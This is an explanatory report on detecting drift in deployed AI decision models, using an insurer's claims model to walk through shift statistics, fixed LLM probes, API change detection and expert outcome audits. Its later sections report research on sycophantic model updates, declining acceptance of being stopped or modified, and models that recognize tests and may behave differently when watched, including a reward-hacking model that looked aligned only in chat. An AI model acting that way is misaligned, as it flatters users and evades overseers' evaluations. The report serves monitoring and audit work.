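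Potgieter and colleagues report that, when nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases behaves like a chi-squared statistic. Here, 1,000 × 0.0114 = 11.4, close to the 11.9 in the table. An alert level of 0.10 on 1,000 claims therefore requires a gap of about ten standard errors. The approval rate would have to reach 45%, which at this pace would happen around week 152, after about 11,600 extra approvals.

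Pooling weeks makes the difference between the two measures even clearer. The average underlying rate is 30.7% in weeks 1 to 13 and 34.4% in weeks 38 to 50. That gap is smaller than the one at week 50, and its PSI is only 0.006, but it equals 6.4 standard errors because each period now contains 13,000 claims.

### Choosing a change that matters

When samples are large, significance tests have the opposite problem and flag shifts too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers go from 50% men to 50.5% men, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Chance would produce a gap that large only 0.15% of the time, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of it.

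Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, found the same problem in US cancer records covering more than 240,000 patients a year. Most comparisons between years were significant by the chi-squared test, although every difference was small. They recommend the PSI instead, but their worked example, which compares patients' ages in 2000 and 2016, enters percentages where the formula calls for proportions. This makes the result 100 times too large. The correct PSI is about 0.03, which is too low to raise an alert.

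Small samples cause false alarms with the population stability index (PSI). With ten categories and 50 cases, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of such samples crossed the 0.25 threshold even though nothing had changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of census data with no drift and set the PSI alert at 0.2. The PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two days with 200.

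Potgieter and colleagues' remedy is to choose a tolerable change in advance and test whether the real change exceeds it. An insurer that can accept a 2-point rise would compare week 50's approval rate with 32% instead of 30%. The 350 approvals are about 2.0 standard errors above that, which is fair evidence that the drift exceeds 2 points. More claims would then strengthen the evidence only if the true rise is more than 2 points.

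Another fixed threshold would not solve the problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose dividing each category's change by √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)), averaging the results, and treating an average above 0.1 as practically significant. Week 50 scores 0.109, just above that threshold, but reaches only about a ninth of the alert level under the other rule of thumb. Neither rule accounts for the cost of a wrongly approved claim, which an insurer can estimate for itself.

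### How often the tests catch a change

The best-known comparison of these methods, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), used two collections of small images and altered the later sample in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing many examples of one class. It varied the strength of each change and the number of images affected, and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate. The table lists some of the methods and the share of all these changes that each one detected.

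| What the test compared | 100 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's scores, by Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 47% | 65% | 79% |
| The raw pixels, by Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 36% | 47% | 72% |
| A classifier's guesses of old or new | 21% | 42% | 67% |
| The model's final decisions, by chi-squared | 22% | 40% | 57% |

Comparing the model's scores worked best, and comparing its final decisions was among the least effective methods. An insurer whose model produces scores therefore has good reason to store them along with its approvals. Weak or partial changes were much harder to find. When only 10% of the images had changed, comparing scores detected 44% of the changes with 500 images and 66% with 10,000.

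Singh's newer comparison used tables of personal data and a drift that built up over ten days, raising people's recorded ages by 5 to 20 years. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, the classifier on up to 46%, and MMD on almost none. The drift affected only one of 14 measurements, so a test that pools all of them can easily miss it. The ranking is more believable than the exact rates, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test may have been stricter than reported. It averaged at most 0.4 alarms in 30 days on unchanged data, but a 5% error rate implies 1.5 even for a single measurement.

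A drift test's sensitivity can depend on which group of patients becomes more common. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. They applied MMD to a combination of image embeddings and model outputs, and replaced part of the later sample with images from one patient group. With 4,000 images per sample, the test detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% for patients over 65. This may be partly because replacing 5% raises the younger group's share from 6% to about 11%, while replacing 30% raises the older group's share from 62% to about 73%. When the added images came from men, the test required 40% replacement with 4,000 images per sample, and with 500 the result was never close to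 significant.

For text, the choice of embedding matters as much as the choice of test. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) sorted embeddings into clusters and measured how the share of text in each cluster changed. They tried six kinds of embedding on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. Word2vec, an older method, consistently detected the changes poorly. Two OpenAI embeddings and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder did well, though none was always the best. Several of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring product built on this method. In more recent tests on reviews and clinical notes, Zhou and colleagues also found that a fixed measure can be slow to detect a change it is poorly suited to.

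### Harmless changes and missed harm

Critics object that a change in the data is not necessarily a change for the worse. *Failing Loudly* itself reports an example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that comes already divided into training and test images. The tests showed that this division, which researchers generally assume is random, is not. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it did not harm the model's accuracy.

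Kore and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Their method detected the arrival of COVID-19 in the X-rays in 2020, after a delay. The model's AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate patients with a condition from those without it, stayed almost flat throughout that period. The researchers present this as a success because the method detected a change in the patients that radiologists could see but the usual performance measure didn't show. A hospital that wanted to know only whether the model still worked might consider the same detection a false alarm.

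Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested the criticism more directly in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, using two public models that read chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, and its last layer combines these into 18 output scores. Because there are far more numbers than scores, the internal numbers can be changed in ways that cancel out and leave every score the same. The researchers made six such changes. MMD raised an alarm for all six when applied to the internal numbers, but for none when applied to five of the output scores.

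They also distorted the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or changing the contrast. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on output scores in 52%. Yet the size of the internal change was no better than a simple average at predicting how much the model's probabilities would worsen. The average change in the output probabilities predicted the worsening with less than half the error.

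The tests can also miss harmful changes. Badea and colleagues repeated the work with two other models and shifted the output scores by fixed amounts. The test on internal numbers missed all six shifts, although it had caught five of six in the original two models. The test on scores caught the four larger shifts, which also made the probabilities less accurate. But watching the outputs is not always better. When the researchers measured harm by how well the model ranked sick patients above healthy ones, the internal test predicted harm best, and the average change in probabilities did worse than the simple average.

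There is strong evidence that a test can raise an alarm when there is no harm, because the six canceling changes leave the outputs the same by construction. It is less certain which measure best predicts harm, because the distortions were artificial and neither of the main models met the accuracy standard that the researchers had set beforehand.

### Using the tests to decide where to look

Defenders reply that these tests are for screening and diagnosis, so an alarm should start an investigation. Kore and colleagues argue that when correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain, a hospital can use an alarm to decide when to collect a new batch. An alarm can also show that an existing audit sample is out of date. Suppose an insurer's model makes mistakes on 5% of routine claims and 20% of complex ones, and the insurer always audits 90 routine and 10 complex claims. The audit will find an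 error rate of about 6.5%. If complex claims grow to half of the total, the true rate becomes 12.5%, but an audit with the same mix will still find about 6.5%.

To check whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label the cases that the classifier was most confident were new, then checking how often the model gets them right. In their experiments, this needed between a hundredth and a thousandth as many labels as there were cases in the sample. The same cases also help diagnose the change, as they did when the sixes turned up. For an insurer, they might all be letters from one clinic that has adopted a new template.

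Badea and colleagues would match the response to the kind of alarm. If only the internal numbers have changed, the hospital should check its scanners, image processing and patient mix. It should retrain the model or go back to an earlier version only if it has supporting evidence from the outputs or from correct answers, or a rule it adopted in advance.

This is a convincing reason to investigate alarms, but not to rely on them to decide when to audit. Suppose new medical guidelines make a common treatment inappropriate, but doctors keep requesting it and the model keeps approving it. Many of the approvals are now wrong, but the claims, scores and decisions look the same as before, so no comparison of the two periods will raise an alarm.

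## Asking the model the same questions again

An insurer can test its model for drift on old claims, so that changes in incoming claims don't affect the result. Suppose it saves 1,000 claims from last spring, along with the model's decisions, and resubmits them every month. If the model now approves more of them, stronger claims can't be the reason. The increase could still come from random variation in the model's answers, an edited prompt or setting, or a new model, but all of these originate with the insurer's system or its provider's.

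Using the same claims also reduces noise. Between two ordinary weeks of 1,000 claims each, the standard error of the difference in approval rates is 2.05 percentage points, largely because the claims differ. With fixed probes, the only noise comes from claims whose decision changes between runs. If 5% of decisions change this way when nothing else has changed, the standard error falls to √(0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 points. An insurer comparing ordinary weeks would need more than eight times as many claims to match that.

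Anyone who can send the model a question can run this kind of test, including regulators, customers and researchers who never see the insurer's records. Facchini's startup pitch was a fixed probe.

### One model, two dates

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the method widely known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one task, they gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and told it to think step by step about whether each was prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

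The June version of GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite, which is the right answer for half of them. It had also stopped showing any steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to think step by step, accuracy fell only from 60% to 51% between versions, so most of the drop seems to come from skipped reasoning. A claims model that stopped reasoning step by step might also fall back on one default answer, which would sharply raise or lower its favorable rate.

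Accuracy can understate how much a model has changed, so Chen and colleagues also counted how often the two versions gave different answers to the same question. On a second arithmetic task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, but 77% of its answers changed. Similarly, an insurer's approval rate on its probes could stay at 30% while the model approved a different 300 claims.

OpenAI had labeled the March and June versions as separate releases, so the differences between them were not evidence of a silent update. *ChatLog* (2023) could also track gradual changes because it repeated questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were below 5%.

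*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the model served under the name gpt-5-chat-latest in August and again in October 2025. Each of 14 conversations opened with a fixed message about a conspiracy theory, a manic idea or some pseudoscience. Another language model then played the user for 20 turns, and a third graded the replies. In August, harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed helpful behavior, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar factor.

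Kaplan points out that OpenAI can give new versions this name, so the company broke no promise. But a customer who had tested the model in August would have been wrong about it by October. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction, because only the opening messages were fixed. The simulated user responded to whatever the model wrote, so small early differences could grow.

The same audit found that an older model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the programming interface as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI presents the two as equivalent. An insurer should therefore send its probes through the same software, prompts and settings that handle real claims.

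### Telling a change from chance

Some answers will differ by chance even if the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues measured how many by asking the same version the same questions again. Kaplan reports that the two sets of answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, far too little to explain most of the differences above.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this kind of check into a formal test:

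1. The auditor sends a set of prompts to a version of the model that they trust, and keeps the answers as a baseline.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is.
3. The auditor chooses a tolerance, *ε*, which is the largest shift in the scores that they will accept.
4. Later, they send the same prompts to the current model and score the new answers.
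5. They bet, prompt by prompt, that the scores have shifted by more than the tolerance, and raise an alarm if the bets make enough money.

The bets follow the same principle as an e-detector. A small neural network, *φ*, converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. If *b* is the baseline score for a prompt and *b*′ is the new one, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / *e*^*ε*

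If nothing has changed, *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′) averages zero. If the shift is within the tolerance, the average is at most *ε*, and dividing by *e*^*ε* removes any expected profit because *e*^*ε* is at least 1 + *ε*. After each batch, the network retrains on the scores so far to find the most profitable difference between old and new. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 times the starting stake, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

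For an insurer, the score can be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Suppose the tolerance is zero and the network assigns −0.2 to approvals and +0.2 to refusals. A claim that the model used to refuse and now approves multiplies the wealth by 1.4. A switch from approval to refusal multiplies it by 0.6, and an unchanged decision leaves it the same. If 7.5% of the claims have switched to approval and 2.5% to refusal, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 240 claims. It would take longer if the network first had to learn which way to bet.

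In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues took three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained away their safety behavior, saving ten altered versions of each. They compared the toxicity of each version's answers with that of the original's. For Llama 3, even the versions closest to the original triggered the alarm in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, and the more heavily altered ones needed fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

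The researchers then tested the tolerance on five versions of Llama 3, each trained on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation or writing code. This training had made the model's answers more toxic. When the researchers set the tolerance to the small shift that different sampling settings produce in the unaltered model, the test flagged all five versions in every run. As they raised the tolerance toward a version's actual distance from the original, the test flagged that version less often, as it should.

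The translation experiment used a looser standard. The researchers accepted any shift no larger than the one produced by adding worked examples to the prompt, which raised Llama 3's average score from 0.168 to 0.177. They then replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that averaged 0.297. The test detected the substitution in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

These results are good evidence that the test controls false alarms, but weaker evidence that it detects slow drift, because the changes were sudden and some were very large. The design does suit slow drift in one respect, because the baseline answers stay fixed and small monthly changes add up until the test can detect them.

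The 5% cap on the chance of a false alarm covers a single audit. An insurer that starts a new audit every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It would have to raise the alarm level from 20 to 240 times the stake to bring that chance back to 5%. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

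### Cheap alarms for updated models

Sending hundreds of prompts every hour is expensive, and a single answer reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Suppose a model's chance of approving a borderline claim rises from 60% to 62% between two dates. An insurer that sees only the decisions would need about 4,800 of them from each date for the gap to reach two standard errors. If the provider also returns the probabilities, a few requests may be enough.

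In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the model the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These values vary even when the model is unchanged, partly because the provider's computers process each request alongside others. The researchers therefore average several readings from each date and take the mean difference between dates across tokens. They then shuffle the dates, as with maximum mean discrepancy, to test whether that difference is larger than chance would produce.

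The content of the probe hardly matters, because retraining a model usually changes all of its weights, which shifts its probabilities on every subject. The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, and it often detected a single step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14. An earlier method that compares whole answers would cost $146, and a multiple-choice algebra test would cost $332. Both were also less accurate.

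Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a specific model served by a specific provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year, on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. All but three of these changes involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

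No provider confirmed any of these changes. Of the four the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The count probably leaves out gradual changes, because the researchers used a moving baseline and flagged a change only when one day's readings differed sharply from the previous day's.

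The method also depends on the provider returning probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, did so. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model should always choose the most likely token. On most prompts the answer is then the same every time, but when two tokens are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences in the computation make it vary. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the answer stops varying.

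The researchers find such prompts by trial and error, sending each candidate three times and keeping it if the answers differ. They found at least one tied prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In tests on altered open models, five tied prompts with three answers each were nearly as accurate as the probability method, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best previous text-only method did slightly worse and cost $67 a year.

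They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. There was some confirmation, because the provider Together AI had announced in its public changelog that it began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger one on January 29. Two of the other changes may reflect a similar swap.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the related problem of whether a reseller supplies the model its customers pay for. They repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because each model has its own favorites. Five such questions and 250 requests, costing between $0.003 and $0.048, were usually enough to tell one model from another across 16 models. But changing the system prompt or other settings sometimes triggered the test even though the model was the same. That is useful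 for an insurer, because an edited prompt can shift approvals as easily as a new model can.

All these tests can detect a change, but they can't show whether it affected claims decisions, since the provider may have changed only its hardware. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap test constantly and investigating more fully when it raises an alarm. For an insurer, that would mean resubmitting the 1,000 old claims.

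The idea behind tied prompts also helps the insurer choose those claims. A claim that the model approves 99% of the time will rarely reveal a small shift, whereas a borderline claim may. But a set of only borderline claims would exaggerate the effect on the business, so the insurer also needs a representative sample to estimate how far the overall approval rate has moved.

### How small a shift the questions can detect

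Kaplan set out to measure the precision of fixed probes. The main set had 180 probes, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and tested self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources or access that its task does not require. A second set of the same size tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate language model labeled each answer as aligned or not.

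Paraphrases add less information than new questions, because a model tends to answer all six versions of a question in a similar way. Kaplan therefore counted each set of six as one question when estimating the noise. Treating the paraphrases as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

For the null test, 40 model versions each answered every self-interest probe twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected with a 5% false-positive rate. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The labeling program gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored an answer, so asking more questions would improve precision much more than improving the labeling program would.

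Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering and gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. With reasoning off, its answers varied more and the smallest detectable drift was 6.5 to 8 points. It was 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, and 11 to 23 points for the 35 harmful requests. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

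By the same rule, the insurer could detect a rise of about 2 points with its 1,000 old claims. In the running example, the approval rate has risen that much by week 20.

Kaplan also needed drift of a known strength, so he trained each model on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each result with the same model trained only on correct answers. This mattered because training on correct answers also lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests, by 19 points, and Kaplan might otherwise have attributed that drop to the harmful answers.

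A preliminary run showed how an overall score can hide a change. Across the seven kinds of behavior tested, the model trained entirely on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower than the one trained on correct advice, well within the noise. But its score on self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. Kaplan retested that topic with new questions, since the original ones had been used to single it out, and found a 12-point drop. Similarly, if an insurer's probes cover 20 kinds of claim, a 20-point rise in one kind could appear as a 1-point rise overall.

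The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model's answers to the repeated questions showed no detectable change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, they had shifted by 15 points at 50%. Medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Readings of the model's internal activity matched the reasoning-off result better, since by 75% they had moved about 70% of the way to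 their values at 100%.

The model does not seem to have been concealing misalignment, since less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Reasoning may have reduced the drift because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Alternatively, reasoning may allow the original safety training to influence the answer again. At 75%, even reasoning limited to 256 tokens, or a few sentences, removed about four-fifths of the drift.

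This is strong evidence that a probe result holds only for the settings used in the probe. An insurer that might shorten its model's reasoning to save money should also run its probes with reasoning reduced or off. The location of the threshold is much less certain. Kaplan tested one small reasoning model, mostly with a single training run at each level, and does not know whether larger models behave the same way. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to 3 points between servers, and a customer who rents a model usually can't choose the server.

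### What the companies' own tests missed

Fixed probes can detect changes only in the behavior they cover. Two incidents in 2025 show how much they can miss, even at companies with large testing programs.

In August and early September, three bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes some requests going to the wrong servers, some answers containing odd characters or broken code, and the system picking lower-quality responses too often. Users noticed the problem first. It initially looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

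The first bug began on August 5, according to a company notice that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Anthropic status* (2025). More than five weeks later, on September 12, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. Another of Willison's blog posts, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting.

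The bugs were hard to detect partly because they affected only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite a peak of 16% for Claude Sonnet 4, but the share was much smaller for most of August. If a bug affects 1% of requests and an insurer sends 1,000 probes, the bug will affect about ten of them. That is too few to stand out from the roughly fifty probes on which the model's answers contradict each other even without the bug.

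Ordinary probes, which open a new conversation each time, would never have triggered one of the Claude Code bugs of spring 2026. Anthropic had meant to delete the assistant's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Instead, the software went on deleting it at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

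OpenAI's tests had a different kind of gap. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who were given the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and began withdrawing the update the following Monday after complaints, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* also describes.

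Complaints would be a poor safeguard against the drift that concerns an insurer, because few people complain when their claim is approved. People complained about Claude because they were getting worse answers. The small group who tried the new GPT-4o are a closer parallel, since they were getting more of what they wanted and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it.

The usual remedy is to widen test coverage after each failure. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, and Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. But a new probe has no baseline, and the provider may already have withdrawn the old version of the model. An insurer can solve this more easily because it has a record of the decision the model made on every past claim. If it has also kept the exact text the model received, it can use any old claim as a probe and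 the recorded decision as the baseline, even for kinds of claims nobody had thought to test.

Token probabilities are another partial remedy, since they can show that a model has been retrained, whatever it was retrained on. They would not have shown the Claude Code bug, which was in the software around the model.

### When a model recognizes the test

If a model can detect tests, it could pass every probe and still decide real cases differently. Kaplan cites several studies which found that models can often detect when they are being tested. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in a model that had learned to cheat during training and became more broadly misaligned. After safety training on chat-style questions, it looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognize the tests, because test questions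 that resemble the training material can miss what the training failed to fix.

Kaplan checked whether models recognizing the probes as tests had distorted the results. Two language models rated each probe from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average rating was 6. If the tested models had been behaving better on obvious tests, the most test-like questions should have shown the least drift. Across the 30 self-interest questions, the ratings had essentially no relationship to drift.

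Kaplan also counted how often Qwen's written reasoning mentioned being tested. The unmodified model and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11 to 15% of probes. When Kaplan put 100 examples of harmful medical advice into the unmodified model's prompt, the figure rose to 75%, but the model's answers on self-interest barely changed.

This is mildly reassuring about accidental drift. Nearly all the probes looked like tests, so the comparison between more and less obvious ones covered a narrow range, and Kaplan had no real users' questions to compare them with. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. The 75% figure is hard to interpret, because a model that was behaving well for the test would show no drift either. Kaplan says the study does not cover a model that hides drift on purpose, and suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use as one defense.

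Providers and resellers could also take advantage of recognizing test questions. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could learn to spot a one-letter prompt and always return the old probabilities. Miao and colleagues note that a reseller could send suspected test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Old insurance claims are harder to recognize as tests than questions about a model's self-interest, especially if the insurer mixes them in with the day's work and updates the dates. But updating the dates changes the question, so the insurer would first have to check that the new dates alone don't alter the model's decisions.

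## Checking a sample of decisions against the truth

In an outcome audit, an expert reviews decisions the model has already made on real claims, so the model has no test to recognize. Researchers call the expert's verdict a label. Only labels show whether the decisions have become wrong, which is usually what the insurer most needs to know.

Changes in the incoming cases are a poor guide to changes in the error rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model on Californian census data to predict income, then applied it elsewhere. People in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differed from Californians by similar amounts on the measurements the model used. But the error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington, and 27.8% in South Dakota. Errors can also rise when the cases look the same as before, as in the earlier example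 of the new medical guidelines.

The drawback is the cost of expert time, so an insurer has to decide how many decisions to review and which ones.

### How many reviews it takes

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of review. Suppose 5% of the model's approvals and 5% of its refusals are wrong at launch. The model then drifts as before, approving one more claim each week, and all the extra approvals are wrong. By week 50, the overall error rate has risen from 5% to 10%.

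To compare an error rate *p*₀ in one period with *p*₁ in another, the insurer needs about this many reviews in each:

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The factor of 2.8 is the same one used in Kaplan's smallest detectable drift, so the audit has an 80% chance of catching the change. For a rise from 5% to 8%, *n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055.

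| Decisions reviewed | Change in error rate | Reviews needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% to 6% | 8,100 |
| All | 5% to 8% | 1,055 |
| All | 5% to 10% | 430 |
| Approvals only | 5% to 18.6% | 85 |

The last two rows describe the same drift. By week 50, 65 of the 350 weekly approvals are wrong, so an audit of approvals alone needs only a fifth as many reviews as an audit of all decisions, but it would miss a rise in wrongful refusals. An audit can also settle a dispute over what caused the extra approvals, because the error rate would not rise if they came from stronger claims.

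An insurer can also divide claims into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately, but it then needs to weight each group's error rate by the group's current share of claims. In the earlier example, an audit of 90 routine and 10 complex claims understated the error rate because complex claims had grown to half of the total. Weighting gives the correct 12.5% on average. But the ten complex claims now carry half the weight, so the standard error is 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a simple random sample of 100 claims. Reviewing 35 routine and 65 complex claims would reduce it to 3.1.

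Weights also let auditors reuse reviews collected for another purpose. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses them to test whether a model treats two groups differently. The test tracks the wealth of a hypothetical bettor, which is multiplied by 1 + *λ*(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁) for each pair of cases, where *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the model's outputs for a member of each group and *λ* is the size of the bet. If the groups have the same average output, the bettor cannot expect to profit. When some kinds of people are more likely to be sampled than others, the auditor multiplies each output by that kind of person's share of the population divided by their share of the sample.

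Chugg and colleagues sampled people unevenly by region, in three ways, from health insurance data with a gap of about 0.06 between groups. Uneven sampling delayed detection, but the weighted test still beat a conventional test run on evenly drawn samples. In simulations, the test also caught a gap that opened gradually. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops related tests for auditors who can see only a model's final decisions.

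A fairness audit can miss a change in the overall error rate, so that rate needs its own check. If a model becomes equally lenient toward both groups, the gap between them stays at zero.

### A bound that is valid at every moment

An insurer that reviews a few claims every week will want to check the results as they arrive. As with approval rates, repeating an ordinary test would eventually raise a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) avoids this with a confidence bound that allows for continuous checking. The method monitors risk, which is the average of any bounded measure of harm. For the insurer, this can be the share of wrong decisions.

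1. Before launch, the insurer reviews a sample of decisions to estimate the nominal risk, which is the error rate under normal conditions, and calculates an upper bound on it.
2. It chooses a tolerance, the largest increase it is willing to accept.
3. After each new review, it calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since launch.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

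The insurer divides its permitted chance of a false alarm, say 5%, between the two bounds. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however the cases change during that time.

Suppose the insurer finds 50 errors in 1,000 reviews before launch. A suitable upper bound on the nominal risk is about 6.5%, and adding a tolerance of 3 points puts the alarm level at 9.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, doesn't account for how rare errors are and would put the alarm level at 12.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found that bounds that adapt to the variability of the data detect harmful changes sooner.

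In one test of the method, a network trained to read clean handwritten digits received images that were blurred, marked with zigzags or shifted off-center. Only shifting the digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the 10-point tolerance, although to a human eye it looks like the least harmful change. In a second test, fog over photographs was consistently harmful only at the heaviest of three levels. The monitor can therefore ignore changes that would set off a distribution-shift test but do little harm.

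### Adding machine-made labels

Experts are expensive, but another AI model can judge thousands of decisions cheaply. Its judgments may be biased, so the insurer can't simply count them as labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine-made labels with a few human ones and use the human labels to remove the bias. In each period, the estimated error rate is

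*R* = *H*ₙ + *η* × (*A*_N − *A*ₙ)

*H*ₙ is the error rate that human reviewers find on *n* claims, *A*ₙ is the rate the AI judge finds on the same claims, and *A*_N is the rate it finds on *N* other claims. The number *η* controls how much the estimate relies on the AI judge.

Suppose human reviewers find errors in 6 of 100 claims, and the AI judge flags errors in 8 of the same 100 and in 9% of another 1,500. The AI judge seems too strict, but that affects both of its figures equally. It flagged a slightly higher share of claims in the large sample, which suggests that the small sample had a slightly lower error rate than average. With *η* = 1, the estimated error rate is 6% + (9% − 8%) = 7%.

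Both sets of claims are random samples from the same period, so *A*_N and *A*ₙ are equal on average and their difference adds no bias, even if the AI judge is terrible. A terrible judge does add noise, so the choice of *η* matters. If the judge and the human reviewers agree on five of the errors in the 100 claims, *η* = 1 makes the estimate about as precise as 127 human reviews would. The best value, about 0.58, makes it as precise as about 186. Zhang and colleagues choose *η* from earlier periods only, because choosing it from the current data could bring the bias back.

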